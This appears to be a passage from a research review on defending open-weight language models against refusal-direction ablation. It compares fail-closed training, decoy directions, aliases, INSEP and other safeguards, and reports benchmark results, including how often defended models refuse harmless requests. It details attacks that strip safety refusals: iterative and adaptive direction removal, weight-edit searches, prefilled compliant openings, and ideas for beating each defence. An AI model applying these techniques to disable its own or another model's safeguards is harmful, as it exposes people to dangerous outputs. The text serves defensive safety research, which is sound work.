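| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

The fine-tuning itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. It also makes every refusal begin by describing the harmful topic, which some developers may not want.

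After the new training, ablation removed less of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In the smaller Qwen model, it reduced the distance between their average representations by 13%, compared with 38% before the training. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as evidence that the training spread refusal over more dimensions.

Another possible explanation is that they estimated the directions from the wrong activations. They used activations on the prompt, but these models write an overview before refusing. The signal that triggers the refusal may form only at the end of the overview, along a direction that can't be found from activations on the prompt. In that case, refusal could still depend on one direction.

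### Removing every direction found so far

Training a model to keep refusing after it loses one direction may make its refusal depend on another. Coalson and Hong try to prevent this by repeating the training. A fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, because the model complies once it loses a single signal.

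Their method runs for ten rounds. Round k consists of these steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that causes refusal when added and stops it when removed, using the optimisation method that Wollschläger and colleagues developed.
2. Add it to the directions from earlier rounds, and compute a matrix Q_k of perpendicular unit vectors that span them all.
3. Run harmful requests with all these directions removed at every layer and token, h′ = h − Q_k Q_kᵀh, and train the model to refuse anyway.
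4. Run harmless requests without any removal, and train the model to keep its next-word probabilities close to those of the original model.

The total loss is

L = −log P(refusal | harmful request, k directions removed) + λ KL(original ‖ trained)

KL measures how far the trained model's predictions on harmless requests have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the balance. The refusals used for training come from the model itself, so it doesn't also have to learn another model's style.

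Coalson and Hong applied this to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Across six kinds of jailbreak prompt, the average attack success rate fell to 1.6%, a reduction of 90% or more on every model. For four of the models they also computed a difference in means and an optimised refusal direction, and removed each separately:

| Model | Difference in means removed, before and after training | Optimised direction removed, before and after training |
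|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5%, 1.5% | 63.5%, 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 92.0%, 0.0% | 93.0%, 17.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 91.0%, 0.0% | 93.0%, 1.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.0%, 0.0% | 44.0%, 0.0% |

General accuracy fell by less than one point. The main drawback was more unnecessary refusals, though the increase varied by model. Llama-2 answered 46% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 72%, and Gemma-2 9B answered 76%, down from 100%. Llama-3's rate fell by only six points, and Qwen2.5 14B's did not fall.

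The strongest evidence of redundancy comes from Llama-3. Removing all ten directions found during training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use the older ones. Removing its ten directions raised the rate to 97%. Both models had several directions that could induce refusal, so having several was not enough to make refusal survive their removal.

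But the model's last round of training was done with exactly these ten directions removed, so the test shows that the training worked under its own conditions. It doesn't show that an attacker would need more than ten directions, because nobody searched the final model for new directions one after another. The single optimised direction in the table already brought the attack success rate on Llama-3 to 17%.

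The later rounds also seem to have had a different effect. The first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, while the last five were hardly active on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that refusal by then relied on nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot capture. Even without losing any direction, the trained Llama-3 model gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests when Coalson and Hong supplied the first words of a compliant response.

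### Methods that do not target the refusal direction

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs activations in whatever way does most harm, instead of removing a chosen direction. At each step, the method searches for a small vector δ that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the residual stream, then trains the model to refuse despite it:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss on refusals, given h + δ ]

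The limit ε keeps the disturbance small. Each search takes several passes through the model, and Yu and colleagues estimate that LAT uses about ten times as much computation as ReFAT.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B, though it might be expected to spread refusal over more. They applied singular value decomposition to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation after LAT, compared with 54% in the original chat model. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original 20.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so LAT may not have made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but it did not protect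 it. The LAT model's direction was also the most effective against the other models, perhaps because the more concentrated signal gave a cleaner estimate.

The limit on δ may explain this. In the a-and-b example, harmful prompts have a = 4, and the model refuses when a exceeds 2. A disturbance of length 1 can lower a only to 3, so the model still refuses without having to learn b. If the disturbance is large enough to prevent refusal, training can compensate by raising a from 4 to 6, which strengthens the signal the model already uses. Ablation sets a to zero however large it is, so the stronger signal gives no protection.

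Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, targets the model's processing of harmful content. One term of its loss penalises similarity in direction between the new and original activations on harmful text, and the other keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. If the first term succeeds, activations on harmful text end up perpendicular to what they were, and later layers can no longer use them. The method therefore resembles representation misdirection for unlearning more than training the model to read b. Xie and colleagues point out that it often yields gibberish where other methods yield a refusal. In their tests, protection against ablation also varied by model, with the attack succeeding on 1.2% of requests to the protected Llama-3 and 66.0% of those to the protected Llama-2.

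A model can also learn to resist jailbreak prompts without using more dimensions. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through R2D2. This method trains a model on jailbreak prompts and keeps updating them to work against the current version. At several points in training, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without disturbing responses to safe prompts. Between steps 100 and 250, this direction moved from a late layer to an early one. The effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the differences between harmful and harmless prompts occupy, stayed close to 1.24 throughout.

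The move to an early layer probably did not itself protect the model. In a comparison model that received only ordinary instruction training, the best direction moved to an early layer sooner, and that model was much easier to jailbreak. The result is compatible with Coalson and Hong's, because R2D2 never removes a direction and gives the model no reason to develop a second one. Lan and colleagues warn that effective rank does not count independent mechanisms. Their result does show that the failure of jailbreaks on a model is not enough to infer that it has acquired redundant refusal directions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) mentions that a model could also resist ablation without using more dimensions if later layers compensate.

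### How many directions an attacker must remove

Suppose m separate mechanisms can each make a model refuse, so an attacker has to disable all of them. Guessing their directions would be hopeless in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, but the attacker may be able to find them from the model's activations. If the model still refuses after one mechanism is disabled, it must be using some other signal, and comparing its activations on harmful and harmless prompts may reveal that signal. If each comparison finds one mechanism, about m rounds are enough, so redundancy seems to make the attack about m times as hard.

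Fairness researchers used the same loop in iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Against ten mechanisms, the attacker would delete ten directions, or 0.24% of the 4,096 dimensions. Each mechanism requires more computation from the defender than from the attacker. Coalson and Hong fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples in every round, while a difference in means requires only averages of activations. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a different kind of defence and tests it against an adaptive attack with several phases.

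A defense that uses signals a difference in means cannot detect may still be exposed at a later layer. After training under ablation, the model in the a-and-b example might refuse when either a or b indicates harm. The class means of b are equal, so a new estimate will not point along b. But to act on b, a later layer has to convert it into something like |b|, whose class means differ. If that layer writes the result along a new direction c, an estimate made there will find c. DeepRefusal's result on Llama-2 fits this pattern, since the old direction had stopped working and a new one partly succeeded.

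Disabling m mechanisms does not always take m removals either. Suppose there are three mechanisms, each of which refuses when its own coordinate exceeds 2. Harmful prompts have the values (4, 4, 4) and harmless ones (0, 0, 0). The difference in means is (4, 4, 4), and projecting it out sends every harmful prompt to (0, 0, 0), which disables all three mechanisms. Testing the coordinates one by one would not reveal this weakness, because deleting any one of them leaves two mechanisms working. The removal dimension reaches three only if the signals vary separately from prompt to prompt, as the signals for violence and fraud did in the two-signal model.

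Real estimates are noisier than this, and an attacker may need more than m rounds or may stop finding useful directions. Qwen3 14B kept refusing most requests after Winninger removed five directions. The last five directions in Coalson and Hong's method could also mean that refusal eventually takes a form these searches miss. Still, by this argument, the difficulty grows with the number of mechanisms the defender has built, not with the thousands of dimensions in the residual stream. Experiments so far have aimed for about ten mechanisms.

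### Refusal that shares directions with useful abilities

A defence can also make refusal share directions with abilities the attacker wants to keep, so that removing refusal damages those abilities. The calculation in *Hidden not Deleted* implies that the damage then depends on how much the removed directions overlap with those the abilities use, not on how many are removed. For example, removing ten directions perpendicular to everything an ability uses would not affect it.

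Models trained on extended refusals showed some evidence of such entanglement. Ablation lowered the fine-tuned Llama-2 model's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original, and made the smallest Qwen model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Candidate directions that removed more refusal also did more damage. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only half a point on MMLU and still refused 90.9% of harmful requests. Damage cannot explain its resistance, so redundancy or a poor estimate of the direction is a more likely explanation.

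Coalson and Hong found clearer evidence in individual neurons. They identified neurons that mattered for responses to harmful prompts but not for ordinary tasks, and switched them off. Three of the four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. After fail-closed training, reaching that rate meant losing about 19%. The trained Llama-3 model reached only 78%, after losing nearly a quarter of its accuracy. Neurons used only for safety had become harder to find, although the training had never targeted neurons.

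In the R2D2 model, the entanglement of refusal and usefulness also harmed the defender. Early in training, the model resisted every jailbreak tested, but it also refused every safe prompt that resembled a harmful one and gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless requests. By the end, it gave at least partly useful answers to 87% of the harmless requests, and jailbreaks optimised against it succeeded 61% of the time. When Lan and colleagues removed the three strongest directions at that stage, refusals of the safe lookalikes rose from 23% to 97%, and useful answers fell to 38%. The affine account of refusal may explain this. If the model's usual values along these directions lie on the side of compliance, setting them to zero moves every request towards refusal.

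This model therefore had a few directions that strongly affected both refusal and helpfulness, and it showed no sign of redundancy. Lan and colleagues argue that evidence of redundancy must show that the model still refuses harmful requests and remains useful after one direction is removed. Fail-closed training comes closest to meeting that standard, but its ten-direction test measured refusal and not usefulness.

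Entanglement deters an attacker only if removing refusal also makes the model's harmful answers worse. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep the original for ordinary work and use the edited copy only for harmful requests, so a lower MMLU score on the edited copy doesn't by itself deter them. Tests of general accuracy, such as those used for extended refusals and fail-closed training, provide only indirect evidence of whether the harmful answers get worse.

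## Making the refusal direction hard to estimate

Fail-closed training and DeepRefusal teach the model to refuse even after an attacker finds and removes the refusal direction. An attacker has to estimate that direction from the model's activations, usually as a difference in means, so a developer can instead edit the model before release to make the estimate wrong. The edited model may still depend on a single refusal direction, but it keeps refusing as long as the attacker removes a different one.

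As with Rank-One Safety Injection, this only helps if the unedited model is not public.

### Adding a decoy

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a large signal to the activations for harmful prompts that has nothing to do with refusal. Their method, DDO, takes over a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each of these neurons reads a, the component of the MLP's input along the refusal direction. It then writes along a unit vector u that is perpendicular to the refusal direction:

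decoy = s · βa² σ(βa) · u

The constants s and β control the size of the decoy. The logistic function σ is close to 0 for large negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones, so the decoy nearly vanishes when a is negative and is roughly sβa² when a is large and positive. Since a is higher on harmful prompts, the decoy appears mainly on those prompts.

Suppose a is 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. With sβ = 2 and σ treated as 1, the decoy is 2 × 4² = 32 on harmful prompts. The difference in means then has a refusal component of 4 and a decoy component of 32. Its cosine with the refusal direction is 4/32.2 = 0.12, so the attacker's estimate is almost perpendicular to that direction. Averaging over more prompts would not correct this, because the true difference in means points along the decoy. When Muhamed and colleagues gave the attacker between 32 and 1,024 prompts of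 each kind, the attack success rate stayed between 6% and 12%.

DDO optimises the vectors u by gradient descent and keeps the rest of the model frozen. Its loss has four terms. Two preserve refusals on harmful prompts and ordinary predictions on harmless ones. The third simulates the attack on the current model and penalises any change the attack makes to the output. The fourth makes the model favour a refusal word over an agreeable one as its first token, because otherwise the model could learn to begin by agreeing and then refuse halfway through the sentence.

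The decoys give little protection without this optimisation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, random perpendicular decoys lowered the attack success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised ones lowered it to 1.8%. Leaving out the simulated attack raised the rate to 43.2%, and leaving out the first-token term raised it to 41.8%.

### How far the estimate can point towards refusal

An attacker may remove several directions instead of one. Suppose the columns of a matrix C are differences between individual harmful and harmless activations, and the attacker removes the k strongest directions in C, found by singular value decomposition. Muhamed and colleagues prove that

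overlap ≤ ‖Π_R C‖ / σ_k(C)

R is the subspace that actually controls refusal, and Π_R is the projection onto it. The overlap is the largest cosine between any removed direction and any direction in R, so it is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. The numerator is the strength of the refusal signal in C. The denominator is the k-th singular value, the strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes.

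Every removed direction has the form Cv/σ, where v is a unit vector and σ is the direction's singular value. The refusal part of Cv is at most ‖Π_R C‖ long, so dividing by a large σ leaves little refusal in the direction. The full proof extends this argument to combinations of the k directions.

If the decoys are perpendicular to R, the bound becomes

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k(A) − ρ)

Here A contains the strength of the decoys in each column of C, ρ is the size of the rest of C, and ρ_R is the size of the refusal part of the rest. In the example, the rest is just the refusal signal, so ρ and ρ_R are both 4. The decoy's strength is 32, and the bound is 4/28 = 0.14, slightly above the true overlap of 0.12.

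The bound holds only if the k-th strongest decoy is stronger than everything else in C. A single decoy therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who removes two directions, since the second could be refusal itself. The defender can add more decoys, but a very large total strength would disturb the model. Suppose the squared decoy strengths sum to at most B². The weakest of k decoys then has strength at most B/√k, reached only when all k are equally strong. Because the bound depends on the weakest of the k, equal strengths give the best guarantee against an attacker who removes k directions.

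The table applies this to the example, with B = 32.

| Directions removed | Bound with one decoy | Strength of each of k equal decoys | Bound with k equal decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 32 | 0.14 |
| 4 | none | 16 | 0.33 |
| 16 | none | 8 | 1 |

A bound of 1 provides no guarantee, so this budget is already too small for 16 directions. Spreading the budget over several decoys also has a drawback, because four decoys of strength 16 protect less well than one of strength 32 against an attacker who removes a single direction.

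Neurons that all read the same direction a act as one decoy, even if they write to different directions, because their outputs rise and fall together. Muhamed and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into groups that read slightly different directions. In tests on Llama-3, going from one group to four raised the success rate of an attack on one direction from 10% to 27%, as the theory predicts, but lowered that of an attack on 16 directions only from 5% to 2%.

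The theory's main recommendation has not been properly tested, because the decoys in these models were far from equal. With four groups, the strongest decoy was still 15 times as strong as the second. The results also vary a lot between versions of DDO. In a separate test of a version with one group, removing 16 directions succeeded on 39% of requests, and removing 32 succeeded on 79%, about the same as on the undefended model.

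### Decoys and the equal-means theorem

DDO seems to conflict with the theorem on linear erasure, because removing the difference in means at a layer makes the class means there equal, whatever that difference consists of. Projecting (4, 32) out of the harmful mean (4, 32) leaves (0, 0), so the average refusal signal disappears along with the decoy, even though the removed direction's overlap with the refusal direction is only 0.12. The bound limits this overlap, but when the decoy is large, the projection can still remove the whole refusal component.

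The likely explanation is that the attacker estimates directions on a model that is running normally, and removing those directions changes the activations. The standard attack estimates each layer's direction from the residual stream at the layer's input. The decoy neurons read the stream later, at the input to the MLP, and write their output back into it. Muhamed and colleagues place them at or before the layers that produce refusal. Each layer's output stays in the stream, so the decoys also dominate the attacker's estimates at later layers.

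The attack's first removals take the decoy out of the stream, and later layers can then write new refusal signal with no decoy beside it. Suppose one of them adds 2 along the refusal direction, giving (2, 0). Projecting out the old estimate, (4, 32), leaves (1.97, −0.25), so nearly all the new signal remains. The theorem doesn't apply here because (4, 32) is no longer the difference in means at that point.

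For this to work, later layers must still be able to recognise a harmful request. Harmful and harmless prompts can have equal mean activations and still differ in nonlinear ways, so some information can survive the first removals. The attack also estimates its directions only at the last token of the prompt, so attention may bring in intact information from earlier tokens.

Squaring a also helps. If earlier removals have halved a from 4 to 2, the decoy falls from 32 to 8. Projecting (4, 32) out of (2, 8) leaves (0.98, −0.12), so about half of the remaining refusal signal survives. A decoy proportional to a would fall only to 16, and the same projection would leave nothing. This may be why linear decoys failed in the experiments, where the attack succeeded on 92% of requests once the attacker had estimated the direction on the defended model.

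The effect of the decoys' placement also fits this explanation. In one test on Qwen3, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests when the decoys were among the layers that produce refusal, and on 35% when they were in earlier layers.

### Results under standard and adaptive attacks

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DDO lowered the standard attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%. The model's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. In five other model families, the attack succeeded on at most 8% of requests. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

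The protection was much weaker against an adaptive attacker, who re-estimates the direction with the earlier removals still in place and then removes all the directions found so far. Muhamed and colleagues ran eight rounds of this attack against a version of DDO with eight groups of neurons. The table compares that version with the undefended model and with RepBend, which had the lowest peak of the trained defences. RepBend fine-tunes a model to change how it represents harmful text.

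| Round | Undefended | DDO | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 4 | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| 5 | 63% | 65% | 43% |
| 6 | 69% | 56% | 56% |
| 7 | 69% | 49% | 58% |
| 8 | 59% | 53% | 42% |

An attacker can stop after any round, so the peak matters most. The peak was 65% for DDO, 75% for a separately tuned version of DDO, and 58% for RepBend.

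The 1.8% and 65% figures are not directly comparable. The first is an average over three judges for a version with one decoy neuron in each edited layer, while the second comes from one judge and the eight-group version. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a related deceptive defence, summarises the adaptive result as restoring attack success to 0.65. Under the judge used in that test, attack success on the undefended model peaked at only 73%, so DDO lowered the peak by eight percentage points.

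The defense did make the attack damage the model more and take more computation. By the fifth round, the defended model's conversation score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17 out of ten. On the undefended model, an attacker reached 73% success in the first round, and the score fell only from 7.89 to 7.47. The extra computation is a weaker deterrent, since all eight rounds took only 15–20 minutes.

DDO also did less well than RepBend against an automated search over weight edits, which succeeded on 18.0% of requests with DDO and 1.3% with RepBend. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend's fine-tuning spreads refusal over many weights, while DDO's compact edit is easier to target. Even so, their attempts to find and disable the decoy neurons raised attack success to at most 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The most direct search relied on the attacker's estimate of the refusal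 direction, which the decoys had corrupted, making the decoy neurons harder to find.

### Replacing the refusal signal with aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a random substitute, called an alias, and then corrects later weights so that they respond as before. The method, AMRA, first changes matrices that write to the residual stream:

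W′ = W + (A − R)ᵀRW

The rows of R are the main directions in which the matrix's outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and the rows of A are random vectors. With one direction r̂ and one alias v, an output y becomes

y′ = y − (r̂ᵀy) r̂ + (r̂ᵀy) v

The first two terms are ordinary directional ablation, performed here by the defender. The third term adds the removed amount back along v. In the three-number example, harmful prompt A had the activation (6, 3, 4) and a projection of 6. Ablation leaves (2.4, −1.8, 4). If v is (0.1, 0, 0.2), adding 6v gives (3, −1.8, 5.2).

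Later layers would not recognise the alias as a reason to refuse. Truong therefore runs the same prompts through the model with and without the first edit, and fits a low-rank matrix M that maps the altered activations back to the originals:

x_altered + M x_altered ≈ x_original

Each later matrix W that reads from the stream then becomes W + WM. For prompt A, the correction must add (3, 4.8, −1.2). The correction is accurate only for activations similar to those used to fit M, and can leave noise on others.

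Swapping r̂ for v is a linear change, so recomputing the difference in means should recover v as easily as it recovered r̂. One possible reason AMRA gives any protection is that different matrices can use different aliases, in which case removing any single direction would not remove them all.

The table shows results with and without AMRA. A higher refusal score means more refusal remains. GSM8K tests school-level arithmetic. Truong re-estimated the direction on each defended model.

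| Model | Refusal score after ablation | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.69, 7.85 | 69.1%, 68.8% | 70.2%, 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −16.01, −1.31 | 74.1%, 69.3% | 56.2%, 33.6% |

The gain on Llama-3 was small and came with little loss of capability. The undefended model had scored 10.03 before ablation and kept more than half of that afterwards, so this test left little room to show a benefit. The gain on Gemma-2 was much larger, but the score stayed well below the undefended model's 7.12 before ablation, and the model lost two-fifths of its arithmetic accuracy. Truong attributes this loss of accuracy to the higher rank of the edits in Gemma-2, which replaced four directions per matrix, compared with one in Llama-3.

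The paper also reports that AMRA models gave harmful answers to about 1% of requests, compared with 2% for undefended models. Because the undefended rate is so low, these figures appear to come from unablated models, and they do not measure how often the attack succeeded. Truong tested only one kind of attack and warns that iterative searches or nonlinear probes might get past the aliases.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) also corrupts a signal and then repairs it, but in two consecutive layers. A trained "bait" corrupts the activations at the layer where the attacker is expected to look, and a second component restores them at the next layer. In four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, this raised the average of the lowest refusal rates that an automated attack could reach from 16.25% to 71.75%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used one direction for the whole model, probably because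 the bait corrupts only a short stretch of the network, so a direction estimated elsewhere can still be accurate.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP, the defence from Brugere and colleagues, shrinks the difference that the attacker tries to measure. It projects activations on the current difference in means and computes a separability ratio:

d = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

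Suppose the projections are normally distributed. If the means are 4 apart and both variances are 1, the ratio is 16/2 = 8, and a random harmful prompt would have a higher projection than a random harmless one 99.8% of the time. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 4, the ratio is 1/8 = 0.125, and this would happen 64% of the time. Shrinking all the activations equally does not lower the ratio, because halving them divides both the numerator and the denominator by four.

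INSEP trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, to minimise

L = λ_d (d/d₀) + λ_r (loss on refusals) + λ_c (loss on helpful answers) + λ_p (loss on refusals after an agreeable opening)

where d₀ is the ratio before training and the λs set the balance. The refusals and answers come from the original model, and the training data leave out its mistakes, such as harmful requests that it answered. The last term teaches the model to refuse even if someone else has written the first words of a compliant response.

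Even if the ratio is low on average, some prompts might remain easy to separate, and an attacker could happen to use those. At each step, INSEP therefore finds the subsets of harmful and harmless prompts that are furthest apart relative to their spread, and trains on them. This search can be exact because, when the prompts in each class are sorted along a chosen direction, the best subset is always a run of neighbours. With 128 prompts per class and subsets of 64, there are only 4,225 pairs of runs to compare, although each class has about 10³⁷ possible subsets.

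Much of the defense's protection against ablation comes from the separability term. When Brugere and colleagues left it out on Qwen2.5-7B, the average harm score after ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Refusal that rests on other structure

In effect, the defender performs a form of linear erasure before the attacker can. If training made the class means exactly equal, the attacker's difference in means would be zero apart from sampling error. An eraser such as LEACE would achieve this in one step, but it would also delete refusal. INSEP instead changes the model gradually, and its other loss terms penalise the model for refusing less. In the *a*-and-*b* example, it would lower the average of *a* on harmful prompts to its average on harmless ones while training the model to refuse based on *b*.

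A model that still refuses harmful prompts in its first words cannot remove the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. The difference in logits between two opening words is nearly a linear function of the last layer's activation. If an opening such as "I" has the higher average logit on harmful prompts and one such as "Sure" has the higher average logit on harmless prompts, the class means in that layer must differ. INSEP can make this difference small relative to the spread of the activations, or move it to parts of the network that the attacker doesn't examine. In Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduced the average length of the difference in means in the last third of the layers from 5.44 to 0.57.

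Erasure was incomplete in the middle of that model as well. Brugere and colleagues measured how well different directions separated new harmful and harmless prompts at one layer, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Measure | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between class means | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUROC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUROC along the best linear direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |

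The difference in means was now useless for distinguishing the classes, but a different direction still separated them almost perfectly. This can happen when the means differ slightly along a direction with very little spread. Suppose the means differ by 0.1 along one coordinate, where each class has a variance of 4, and by 0.2 along another, where each has a variance of 0.0016. The squared distance between the means is 0.05, as in the trained model. The separability ratio is 12.5 along the second coordinate alone but only 0.03 along the difference in means, because that direction includes the high-variance first coordinate.

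Brugere and colleagues also tried removing this better direction, as an attacker could. On the original model this attack was weaker, with a harm score of 0.40 compared with 0.54 for the difference in means. On the INSEP model the two attacks scored 0.036 and 0.032, so neither worked. The better direction separates the classes from the first layer of the original model, before refusal could have formed. It probably reflects the prompts' subject matter, which the model needs to recognise harm, rather than the decision to refuse.

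The experiments show that refusal in INSEP-trained models no longer depends on either direction, but they don't identify what it depends on instead. It could be a nonlinear signal, such as the spread of *b*, or several weak linear ones. Part of the signal may also form at token positions that INSEP did not train, since the standard version reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could also take their estimate from any of the four tokens before it, the worst-case harm score was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.13.

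### What a nonlinear attacker could find

Nonlinear classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests after INSEP, with AUROCs of 0.95 or higher. The activations therefore still contain information about harmfulness, without which the model could not refuse some requests and answer others. If a defender made this information unrecoverable by any possible probe, the model's later layers could not use it either.

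A future attacker could exploit this by fitting a nonlinear edit. In the *a*-and-*b* example, they could move harmful prompts from ±3 to ±1 along *b*, so that later layers would process them as harmless. Brugere and colleagues know of no attack that estimates refusal nonlinearly and then builds the result into a model's weights, but they expect one to appear. Someone who runs an open-weight model could also apply such an edit in the code, without changing the weights.

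Separating the classes would be easier for an attacker than finding the difference that later layers use for refusal. The failure of the best linear direction shows that a difference that separates the classes need not be the one those layers use. Erasing all the nonlinear information would make that search unnecessary, but on fairness data this often reduced task accuracy substantially. It would be more practical to try candidate edits and keep those that stop refusals, which doesn't require understanding the mechanism. Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against attackers who optimise a direction on the defended model in this way, so even a linear search might find something that the difference in means misses.

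## How the safeguards compare under the same attacks

Safeguards that train refusal to survive the loss of a direction do not reliably beat other safeguards under the same attacks. The ranking depends on the model, the attack and what the experimenters count as success. INSEP did best in the largest comparison, but its developers ran that comparison. The result also does not show that INSEP spreads refusal over more directions.

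### What a fair test needs

A safeguard can look stronger than it is if it is tested only against the attack it was built for. Brugere and colleagues reviewed the original evaluations of eight earlier defences. No evaluation used more than one attack that removes refusal directions, compared the defence with more than four others, or covered more than five models.

Muhamed and colleagues compared safeguards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their results show that testing with only one attack can miss weaknesses. The first two columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered before any attack.

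| Safeguard | Ablation | Automated search over weight edits | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |

ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed, nearly stopped standard ablation but gave almost no protection against the automated search. Latent adversarial training did about as badly against the search and also made the model refuse four-fifths of the harmless requests.

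Tests should also let the attacker adapt to the defence. The eight-round adaptive attack that Muhamed and colleagues ran on RepBend and their decoy method, DDO, also reached peak success rates of 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breaking. Standard ablation had succeeded on less than 5% of requests against all four defences.

An attack can also have a low success rate because the model is broken, since classifiers that score harm usually treat gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal as safe. In the first round of the adaptive attack, the ReFAT model's conversation score fell to 2.46 out of ten, so poor output explains part of its apparent resistance. In another example, from Brugere and colleagues, a model protected by abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) was asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog and replied that it did not know what "controversial" and "strong emotions"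 meant.

To catch such failures, Brugere and colleagues measure three things besides harm. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, directness is the share that answer the question asked, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Judged on harm alone, INSEP looked better when they trained it without the loss term that preserves helpful answers. Average harm fell from 0.06 to 0.03, but only 58% of that version's responses were direct.

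The results also depend on how a test counts refusals. On 500 harmful requests to an ART model, a search for stock phrases found 8 refusals, while a language model acting as judge found 186. Most of the difference came from evasive replies that neither refused nor helped. However, the judge also miscounted 37 harmful answers from an INSEP model as refusals.

Results also vary between training runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the overall score for AMRA, the alias method, averaged 0.42 over three runs, with a standard error of 0.20. A single run could have placed AMRA near the top or the bottom.

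### The INSEP benchmark

In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues reported a benchmark that tested seven defences against five attacks on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The defences were INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and Booster, which protects against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained every defence three times on every model.

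Four of the attacks edit the model's weights. The first is ordinary ablation. The second, affine editing, uses the average for harmless prompts, rather than zero, as its reference point. The third removes several directions at once, each computed from a different group of harmful prompts, and the fourth is an automated search over edits. The fifth attack supplies the first words of a compliant response and leaves the weights unchanged. Each weight-editing attack had several versions, and Brugere and colleagues scored a defence against the strongest version that kept the model coherent.

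They combine the measurements into one composite score:

composite = (1 − H) × min(C, D, 1 − R) × min(1, K/K₀)

H is harm on a scale from 0 to 1, C is coherence, D is directness and R is over-refusal. K is the defended model's MMLU score and K₀ is the undefended model's. The formula takes the minimum of the three behavioural measures, so a good result on one cannot offset a failure on another.

For example, Llama-3.2-1B without a defence had an average harm of 0.60 and a lowest behavioural measure of 0.94, so its composite score was 0.40 × 0.94 × 1 = 0.38. Latent adversarial training cut harm to 0.003, but the model then refused 87% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, or 0.66 of its original value. Its composite score was therefore 0.997 × 0.13 × 0.66 = 0.09, lower than with no defence.

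The table gives composites averaged over the eight models. The first column uses the average harm over the five attacks, and the second uses the harm from whichever attack worked best on each model.

| Safeguard | Average over attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Booster | 0.47 | 0.23 |
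| None | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ReFAT | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.38 | 0.33 |

INSEP had the highest average composite on all eight models. Every other defence scored below the undefended model on at least one. ART and latent adversarial training did so on two models and ReFAT on five. When the attacker could pick the best attack, INSEP also lost the least, 7%, while latent adversarial training lost 58%.

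INSEP was weakest on Mistral-7B, where harm averaged about 0.3. With circuit breaking, harm there was close to zero, but only 62% of responses were coherent. Even so, circuit breaking beat INSEP in the worst case, by 0.58 to 0.56. INSEP also raised over-refusal on Phi-4 from about 10% to 22% and lowered MMLU scores by three to four points on four of the five largest models.

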